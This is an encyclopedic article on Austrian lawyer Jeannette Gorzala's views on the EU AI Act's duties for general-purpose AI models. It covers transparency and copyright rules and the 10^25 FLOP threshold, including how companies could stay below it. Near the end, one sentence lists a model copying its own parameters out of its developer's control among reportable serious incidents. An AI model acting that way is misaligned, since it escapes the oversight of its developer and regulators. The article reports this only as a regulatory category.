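# Jeannette Gorzala on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

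## Jeannette Gorzala and the EU rules for general-purpose AI models

Jeannette Gorzala is an Austrian lawyer who works on business law and artificial intelligence. She spoke for an association of European AI companies while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Some of her public comments concern general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Act sets separate duties for the companies that provide such models, and these duties have applied since August 2025.

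Jeannette Gorzala's few comments on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models date from the months after EU lawmakers reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, before there was a final text.

### Roles and interests

Stadt Wien's *AI Expert\*innenpool Überblick* (2024), a directory of the experts who advise the City of Vienna on AI, gives the fullest dated account of her professional roles. In September 2024 she was the founder of the law firm go_legal and of Act.AI.Now, a training platform for AI literacy. She was also chief policy officer of the think tank AI Austria, deputy chair of the Austrian government's AI advisory board, and Vice President of the European AI Forum, an umbrella organisation of national AI associations. She previously worked in international law firms and investment banking.

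She has probably left her post at the Forum since. The Forum used to have several vice presidents at once, so a new name alone would be weak evidence that she had left. But the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* on its newly elected board names Chloé Plédel of Hub France IA and Piotr Mieczkowski as vice presidents, and a Forum report on a summit of 18 November 2025 also lists Mieczkowski as Vice President.

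It is uncertain whether Gorzala still holds her post on Austria's AI advisory board in 2026, because the last dated confirmation is the Viennese one of September 2024. The government presented the board on 12 December 2023, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023). An undated speaker profile, SwissCognitive's *Jeannette Gorzala*, lists her as vice chair of the board and as head of both go_legal and Act.AI.Now. It is also the only source for her membership of working groups at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and it doesn't name the groups or give dates.

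Stadt Wien credits Gorzala with representing more than 2,000 European AI companies in the legislative process. That figure comes from the European AI Forum and counts the members of associations in nine countries, not firms that each gave her a mandate. In WomenTech Network's *Jeannette Gorzala, Vice President at European AI Forum*, an interview for a 2024 conference, she said she had spent four years on technology regulation, mainly on the AI Act, and wanted to "elevate" the concerns of AI entrepreneurs.

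She also sells advice on the law she helped to shape. UNLEASH's *Jeannette Gorzala*, another speaker profile, describes her as regularly advising clients on preparing for the Act and introducing generative AI, and European Forum Alpbach's *Jeannette Gorzala* lists Fortune 500 companies and public institutions among those she has advised. Her two interests conflict, because start-ups want light duties, whereas a compliance adviser has more work when the duties are heavy or hard to read. Neither interest disproves anything she has said, but she was a party to the negotiations rather than an outside observer.

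### Her public statements

Gorzala assesses the rules for general-purpose AI models in any detail in only one source, *According to all the rules of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview on the website of Schrack Seconet, a Viennese maker of fire-alarm and communication systems. The interview is undated, but the interviewer's first question mentions an agreement on the Act "just recently", which places the conversation soon after the final round of negotiations in December 2023.

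The interviewer asked whether the two-tier risk system for "Large Language Models" was a good solution. Gorzala replied that too little is known about the new models to assess their risk easily, partly because the science is young and partly because providers are not very transparent. She welcomed the duties to document models and pass on information because she expected them to show how the models work and where regulators could adjust the rules. She was less happy with sorting models by the computing power used in training, a criterion she thought easy to circumvent. She added that further implementing rules would follow.

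In the same interview, she denied that regulation was holding Europe back, and pointed out that Europe had produced no major generative AI company even before the Act existed. She blamed late investment and the loss of talent to the United States. She thought Europe's opportunity lay in multimodal models (those that combine text and images, for example), smaller models for particular industries, and open source, rather than in a European copy of ChatGPT.

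Her other appearances from these months only touch on the subject. In the European AI Forum's *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023), a press statement of 10 December, she called it "a gratifying achievement" that lawmakers had adopted several of the Forum's recommendations, without specifying which. In the same statement, Daniel Abbou, the Forum's president, criticized the split between models with and without systemic risk. On 8 February 2024 she gave a keynote titled "Is an open-source community around AI possible?", listed in her speaker entry for an AI conference, WAICF's *Jeannette GORZALA*. A recorded talk followed in March.

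On 16 April 2024, Gorzala spoke at a forum in the Austrian parliament. Parlament Österreich's *KI-Anwendungen in Österreichs Wirtschaft* (2024) is the verbatim transcript. Her keynote on media and democracy covered deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content, but not the duties for general-purpose models. She came closer to that subject in the panel discussion, where she counted three or four large providers, naming OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic. She called the market "de facto" an oligopoly and said that more variety and more specialised models would improve it. She also said that Europe lacked the chips and computing clusters to train such models itself.

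The record of Gorzala's views on the rules themselves consists of one interview answer. It predates the final text of the Act, the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice (the voluntary code of July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance), so it cannot be taken as her judgment of any of them.

### Why the first draft had no rules for these models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Lee and Chaudhry, in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, describe that draft as "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI" and add that few people outside the field had heard of the term. The omission also followed from the draft's design, which sorted AI by what people use it for and so depended on knowing a product's purpose. The Commission wanted to prohibit a few practices, set strict requirements for sensitive uses such as the screening of job applicants,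 and leave most of the rest alone.

The same large language model can summarise a contract, write software or answer a patient's questions, and its developer may never learn which of these a customer has in mind. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this specialist concern a political one, and the service reportedly reached 100 million users quickly. The following spring, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) observed that AI regulation in the EU and elsewhere had focused on conventional models rather than large generative ones.

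Regulating only the uses of AI also posed a practical problem, because the company selling a finished product would be responsible for it even when its most important part came from someone else. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model cannot explain how the model was trained unless the developer supplies that information. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, cites the fact that many other systems are built on these models as a reason for having rules for them.

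Gorzala told the Austrian parliamentary forum that the Act was essentially product-safety law for AI systems, setting out how developers must design them for use in sensitive areas. That is a fair description of the 2021 design and most of the final Act, but it fits the chapter on general-purpose models less well, because the duties there apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

### Model, system and provider

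*General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the definition in Article 3(63) of the Act. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into various other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the provider brings the model to market. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

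Engineers cannot measure "significant generality" directly, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a numerical threshold. As SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) summarises the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The category is therefore wider than the "Large Language Models" in Gorzala's interview, since it can also include an image generator.

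The law distinguishes the model from the system that people use. OpenAI built the system ChatGPT from its GPT model by adding, among other things, a window in which users type their questions. According to the DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, a model combined with a user interface becomes a complete AI system. The Act has no category for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, but the European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because it has some form of interface. The rules for both models and systems then apply.

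The provider of a model is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider does not have to charge for the model or be based in Europe. Providers can place a model on the market in several ways, including, according to Freshfields, through software libraries, direct downloads and application programming interfaces (APIs). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers.

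If an Austrian insurer builds a customer chatbot on GPT through an API, OpenAI remains the provider of the model. The insurer becomes a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model. It must follow any rules the Act sets for the chatbot, but it does not have to give the Commission documentation on how OpenAI trained GPT.

The line is less clear when a company alters the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on its own data). *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group from the original providers, the integrators who build systems and the deployers who use them. As a rule of thumb under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the altered model if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.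 Few companies that adapt a large commercial model will come near that threshold.

This division of labour helps explain Gorzala's position. If only three or four large providers dominate the market, as she told the parliamentary forum, most of the businesses behind the Forum's 2,000 must be building on other companies' models. They mostly benefit from a provider's duty to document its model and share information, because they receive the documents without having to write them.

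### The two tiers

By autumn 2023 the negotiators broadly agreed that general-purpose models needed some rules, but not on how many models should be subject to the stricter ones. Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, circulated a plan with three levels: transparency duties for all foundation models (the older name for general-purpose models), extra duties for "very capable" models as measured by training compute, and further duties for systems with very large numbers of users.

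The European AI Forum and the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic responded on 24 October 2023 with a joint statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They accepted the idea of tiers but rejected compute as the dividing line, partly because they thought companies could easily circumvent it. Gorzala's name is not on the statement, but she later made the same point in her interview.

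The signatories wanted a developer's duties to depend on how open its model was. Every developer would have to document its model and its training, test the model internally for weaknesses and cooperate with the authorities. Developers that also published the model, the documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Those that kept their models closed would also have to submit them to outside testers before release and to independent audits afterwards, and inform the companies building on them.

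The proposal had a logic, because outsiders can examine an open model for themselves. Oddly, though, a small closed model would have faced outside testing and audits, while the most powerful model in the world could have avoided both if its developer published it. A developer cannot undo publication if someone later finds the model dangerous.

Germany, France and Italy resisted any binding rules for foundation models. On 7 December 2023, during the last round of talks, an expert at a briefing by Science Media Center Germany (2023) welcomed signs that the three had lost. The expert argued that self-regulation would not work because a company can leave a voluntary arrangement, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter. Four months later, Gorzala made a related argument in parliament about AI systems in general, saying that serious harm had occurred even though voluntary ethics guidelines had existed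 for years.

The final Act has two tiers. The first, set out in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, requires all providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The second covers models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which is 100 times the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

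The Forum preferred to divide models by openness, but the Act treats openness only as grounds for an exemption. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the first-tier duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

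## Documentation, transparency and copyright duties

In the Schrack Seconet interview, Gorzala argued that the documentation duties would fill a gap in knowledge, which exists because the science is young and providers disclose little. Better knowledge would then make it easier to target particular risks.

Her complaint about providers has held up. Large developers have become less open about their training data, according to Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*. The weak point in her argument is that she said transparency would "enable us to better understand" the models without saying whether "us" meant regulators, scientists, customers or the public. The Act gives each of these groups something different.

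Gorzala did not think the legal text would be enough by itself. Earlier in the interview she called implementation the crucial issue and asked how the future AI authority would enforce the rules.

### Who receives what

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Does it apply to open-source models without systemic risk? |
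|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | Companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems | No |
| Copyright policy | Article 53 names no recipient | Yes |
| Training-content summary | The public | Yes |

The technical documentation is the most detailed of the four. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to record the model's architecture and number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). The provider must also explain its main design choices, where the training data came from and how it selected the data, how it looked for biases, and how much computing power and energy it used. Article 53 also requires the results of the provider's own evaluations.

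Downstream providers receive a shorter, more practical version of the technical documentation. *Annex XII* covers the model's architecture and the type and origin of its training data, but not the reasons for design choices, the computing power or the energy use. It adds details engineers need, such as software versions and the maximum input length. An insurer building a chatbot on GPT should learn enough from this documentation to understand the model's limits and meet the insurer's own duties under the Act, although OpenAI may protect its trade secrets.

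Authorities must keep the information they receive confidential. *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, covers business information and trade secrets, including source code. A university researcher who wants to know how a company filtered its training data has no right to the documentation they hold.

Gorzala's argument is therefore strongest if "us" means regulators. The AI Office can compare confidential documents from competing companies, which no company or outside scientist can do. But it has to request them first, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

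The argument works less well for the young science she mentioned. Annex XI covers how a company made its model, but that does not explain why the model gives a particular answer. Developers don't fully understand this, so they cannot document it.

### What the public can see

The training-content summary is the only one of the four documents that a provider must publish. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it is meant to make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Providers must use the July 2025 template, which the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline".

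The template is a six-page form. A provider first identifies itself and the model, then lists its data sources by type: public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic data (data that other AI models generated). Finally, the provider explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that the form gives the provider too much discretion. It permits general descriptions where a rightsholder would need the names of datasets. A photographer may learn that a company collected images from the web but be unable to tell whether hers were among them.

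Margoni and King doubt that giving more detail about most training data would expose trade secrets, though companies can make that argument. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, hardly meets these conditions. A company's method for choosing and filtering its sources might, but the template does not require companies to disclose it. Some private collections, such as annotated medical images, could also qualify.

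Margoni and King want an authority rather than the provider to decide what counts as secret. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of secrecy. The analogy is reasonable but incomplete, because Article 53 gives a photographer no equivalent of the right people have under data protection law to access their own data.

For several months, the largest providers published no summaries. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish them began to apply, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of training data in the documents that accompanied these models. Tech Policy Press suspected that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

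Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched systematically for public summaries of training content for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). By January 2026 they had found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not use its title.

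They scored all five against 242 criteria. Apertus, a family of Swiss models, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 received 33% and 25%. A high score means that the provider filled in the form clearly and completely, but outsiders cannot check the answers against the training data.

The position had improved by August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that Google, Anthropic and Mistral had published summaries by then, though the researchers found the pages almost by accident. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* still lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra among the models for which it could find no summary. The timing suggests that the large providers responded more to the prospect of enforcement than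 to the duty itself, which supports Gorzala's emphasis on implementation.

### How the copyright policy works

Companies copy enormous numbers of texts, images and recordings to train a model, and copying normally requires the rightsholder's permission. A 2019 EU directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to generate information. Under Article 4, a company may copy works for this purpose if it has lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out.

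To opt out, a rightsholder must expressly reserve the right "in an appropriate manner", for example by machine-readable means if the work is online. A newspaper can add a robots.txt file to its website that lists the pages crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should not fetch. A provider that wants to mine those pages then needs the newspaper's permission.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for finding and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. Peukert (2026) explains in *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law* that, for companies that follow the Code of Practice, this involves undertaking to respect robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals, to build in safeguards against output that infringes copyright, and to forbid customers to use the model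 for infringement.

The Act's preamble extends the duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Peukert asks whether this can bring copying in other countries, such as the United States, under EU copyright law, since copyright law normally applies only within its own territory.

Article 53 gives authors no right to payment, and an opt-out that a novelist adds today does not remove her books from models already trained. The provider does not have to publish its copyright policy. Margoni and King conclude that a novelist cannot obtain the policy, but that the AI Office can through its general monitoring powers.

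### What Gorzala told the creative industry

On 14 March 2024 Gorzala spoke about the Act and the creative industry at IRCAM, a research institute for music and acoustics in Paris. The published abstract, IRCAM's *Decoding the AI Act* (2024), singles out general-purpose models for their significant impact on the creative and media sector. It mentions the large datasets behind them and their ability to generate text, images and video. The talk's title includes the phrase "solved and unresolved Questions", but the abstract does not identify these questions or mention copyright.

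A month later, in the keynote that Parlament Österreich transcribed, she used "transparency" differently, to mean telling people when they are dealing with a machine and labelling AI-generated content. She complained that every rule came with an exception, which confused consumers and media companies, and she asked whether people could use the same technology to remove the machine-readable labels.

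She also presented artificial versions of the voices of Édith Piaf and the Austrian singer Falco as an opportunity for the media, without discussing who holds the rights. Later, a member of the audience listed copyright among the legal questions facing small companies. In reply, Gorzala praised Austria's AI service office and compared how other countries were organising their authorities, but did not address copyright.

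### The dispute over copyright

In July 2025, before the Commission published the template, IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) quoted a statement that the template had to make copyright enforceable in practice and that creative sectors and rightsholders had to take part "formally and directly" in drafting it. On 11 August, after the template came out, Creatives Unite, a newsroom for the cultural sector, reported in *New EU AI Rules* (2025) that stakeholders were disappointed with the new rules.

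The Commission takes the opposite view. In its August 2025 announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, it promised clearer information about training and better enforcement of copyright. It had received more than 430 responses to a consultation in the summer of 2024.

The July statement had demanded a direct role in drafting, however, not just a consultation, and Blankvoort and colleagues criticise the Commission for completing the template behind closed doors. In IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, praised the template as an "easy-to-use document" that would help providers comply, but rightsholders wanted one that would be easy for them to use.

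Even a perfect summary would not settle whether the training was lawful, and courts disagree on that question. FAU's *AI training and copyright* (2025) discusses the case that the music rights organisation GEMA brought against OpenAI in Munich. In November 2025, the regional court ruled that the model itself contained reproductions of protected content, and held OpenAI directly liable for infringing output. In *Getty v Stability AI*, the High Court in London decided that a model did not contain such copies, but its judgment does not bind EU courts.

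Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, sides largely with the providers. He argues that judges should read copyright law and the AI Act consistently, because both seek a fair balance between protecting authors and promoting innovation. From this he concludes that:

- training a generative model can count as lawful text and data mining;
- only technical signals that crawlers can read are valid as machine-readable opt-outs;
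- a model is not an infringing copy of the works used to train it;
- a provider's liability for infringing output extends only to taking adequate preventive measures.

On his reading, a photographer who merely writes "no AI training" under her pictures has not opted out.

Peukert's case is strongest on training. Article 53 refers directly to the opt-out in the 2019 directive, which would make little sense if the mining exception could never cover training these models. His case is weaker on whether a model contains copies. He points out that the Act allows companies to sell models trained on unlicensed content, but a rule on market access does not determine what is stored in a model's parameters.

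The disagreement also qualifies Gorzala's expectation, in the Schrack Seconet interview, that the Act would create a single AI market "with equal rules for everyone". The duty to have a copyright policy is the same across the EU, but as Peukert notes, it applies on top of 27 national copyright laws. Those laws are harmonised, but a provider may still win in one member state and lose in another until the EU's Court of Justice settles the disputed points.

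### The exemption for open-source models

The exemption covers the technical documentation and the information for downstream providers. To qualify, providers must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The licence must let others access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a research-only licence would not be enough. The licence may require users to credit the original provider, according to the definition quoted by Interoperable Europe. A company that charges for its model cannot claim the exemption, according to a passage of the preamble that Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

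The copyright policy and the training-content summary remain compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, this is because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the provider complied with copyright law.

The exemption helps the developers Gorzala saw as Europe's opportunity, but it also frees them from the documentation she welcomed. Regulators do not get the provider's account of its design choices, data selection and energy use, which nobody can work out from the published parameters. However, scientists can run an open model on their own computers, change it and examine how it works inside, which is more useful to a young science than a confidential file at the AI Office.

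Gorzala also hoped for smaller, specialised models, since finance, medicine and security have different requirements. A model that can only read X-rays is not a general-purpose model, so none of the four duties applies to it, although the Act's rules for medical uses may apply. Another reason she gave in parliament for developing more models in Europe was that existing ones have difficulty with rare languages, for which there is little data.

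Bielik, a model from the Polish open project SpeakLeash, comes close to what she described. SpeakLeash adapted it from a model by the French company Mistral, using Polish and EU legal and administrative material as well as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. SpeakLeash also had a summary of its training content online before researchers could find one from Mistral.

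## The 10^25 FLOP threshold and the duties for models with systemic risk

Gorzala's one objection to the rules concerned the line between the two tiers. In the Schrack Seconet interview, she called sorting models by training compute "critical", which is probably a literal translation of the German *kritisch* and here means problematic. She said a mathematical value of this kind is "easy to circumvent". The website prints the threshold as "1025 flops" because the superscript formatting is missing.

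She also said that only models with at least 10^25 FLOP count as carrying systemic risk. The final Act is less rigid. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model counts if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Reaching the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Her summary was fair for an interview that predates the final text, but the difference weakens her objection, because a company that keeps its model below the threshold avoids the presumption but can still be subject to the rule.

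### Contesting the presumption and designating other models

A provider that disagrees with the presumption must send its arguments to the Commission along with its notification. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless, because in the Commission's view the risks remain and the provider still has to manage them. The duties continue to apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments.

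The Commission does not tie "high impact capabilities" to a fixed level, and expects the required level to rise as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training compute the research institute Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the most advanced models of 2023. A new model with the same capabilities would be far behind the most advanced models in late 2026. Since the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, a provider whose model is only just above it should have a reasonable chance of persuading the Commission.

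The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. It lists criteria from Annex XIII such as the model's capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. In a separate answer on AI agents, it adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

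### Calculating training compute

For many large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to correct the parameters.

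Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. The smaller model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

Providers can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it reaches. In one example, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

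A provider may use any method to estimate training compute if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a company cannot lower its total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic. More detailed rules determine what counts toward the total.

| Computing work | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
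| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing parameters that the provider merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
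| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Research that only teaches the engineers something | No |

### Ways around the threshold

The simplest way to avoid the presumption is to keep training compute below the threshold. The guidelines don't forbid a company from training a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for example. But it cannot split a bigger project into stages and count each one separately, because the European Commission treats all the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, even after release. Another 6 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning would put this model above the threshold.

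Within the margin of error, a provider could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The reporting duty also has a gap. As the Commission reads the Act, providers currently have to notify it only when a model crosses the threshold or when they make a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a company found a way to build an exceptionally capable model with less compute, the Commission would have to discover this for itself.

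Few leading developers would want to stop early, though, because they would fall behind. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold.

Distillation further supports Gorzala's criticism. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its output to train a smaller "student", which can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the 400-billion-parameter model above is the teacher and the 70-billion one is the student, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher do not count towards the student's total. The compute used to generate private training data does count, but generation takes only about two operations per parameter per token. If the teacher generates one trillion of the student's 15 trillion training tokens, this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the student's total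 to 7.1 × 10^24. The teacher would have to generate more than 4.6 trillion tokens for the student to exceed the threshold. If the company published the synthetic data, the compute used to generate it would not count either.

This matters less if the company also sells the teacher, because the more capable of the two models is then in the upper tier anyway. The position is less certain if the company keeps the teacher to itself. The European Commission counts purely internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product to others, but does not say whether training a student meets that test. It also lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. A strict regulator could perhaps argue that a company's own student is a later stage of the teacher, although the Commission does not take that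 position in its guidelines.

A company might also modify someone else's model and stay under the one-third limit at which a modifier becomes a provider. Above that limit, if the original model has systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

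The one-third rule has some odd results. If the original model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25, so another company could use 1.1 × 10^25 to modify it, more than the threshold for a new model, without becoming a provider. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so based on compute alone neither company would have to notify anyone. However, the one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying question is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

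Companies that modify a model often won't know how much compute was used to train the original. If they cannot estimate it either, the limit on the compute they use to modify a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model as large as Grok-3, that is about 46 times lower than the normal limit, so companies can take on duties they would not otherwise have because the original developer kept its training compute secret.

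Finally, a developer can make a model better by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, as OpenAI does with o1. Two copies of a model with the same training total may therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long each may work on a problem. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite models like o1 as one reason the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. The guidelines contain no rule for counting the compute used to answer questions, and the Act's preamble refers to work that improves a model "prior to deployment". Since a count of training operations does not capture these differences in capability, the Commission would have to address them through designation.

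### Why the threshold has stayed where it is

The reasons for measuring compute are mainly practical. Erben and colleagues point out that a company can estimate it before development starts, that outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to verify it without seeing trade secrets, and that it rises with the money a developer has to spend. They accept that compute measures capability imperfectly but find the alternatives worse. For instance, the number of users is unknown until a model is on the market, and benchmarks can't be run until there is a model to test.

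So far, evasion looks like a smaller problem than the number of models the threshold covers. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Its list stops around the middle of 2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher. Epoch AI estimated many of the compute figures from benchmark scores because the developers had not published enough information. In its own checks, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Mistral is the only European developer on the list, with two models.

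Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The current threshold no longer does that, and raising it tenfold would work only for a short time. Epoch AI separately projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary EU legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The official text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

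Gorzala expected further legal acts, which the Act provides for, but the threshold had not changed two and a half years after her interview. The July 2025 guidelines, which do not bind providers, answered many of the questions about how to count training compute. One argument for waiting is that companies plan training runs long in advance and want to know which rules will apply. But a threshold that covers ordinary models makes the Commission spend time on providers who can show that their models are no longer exceptional.

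### What providers above the line must do

The first duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to give notice while it was still planning the model. It would report the estimate to two significant digits, as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the calculation.

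If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and impose a fine. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a provider cannot legally postpone them by waiting for the Commission's decision. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four further duties. One is to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. None of Gorzala's known statements deals with notification or these four duties. But she has complained that too little is known to assess the risks, and the evaluations address this more directly than the documentation she welcomed, because they require a company to find out what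 its model can do, not just record how it was built.

The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, release or use. This duty lasts throughout the model's life, which the European Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run. A company therefore cannot leave the assessment until shortly before launch, and must continue it once customers are using the model. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter sets out how to assess and reduce these risks.

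Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters, as serious incidents, along with cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. The remaining duty is to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Someone who steals the parameters can run the model without the provider's safeguards, and the provider cannot withdraw the copy.

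## The AI Office, the Code of Practice and the start of application in August 2025

Gorzala told Schrack Seconet that the crucial point after the political agreement was how the EU would implement it. She wanted to know what the guidelines would look like, "especially in high-risk areas and for generative AI models", and how the future AI authority would monitor and enforce the rules.

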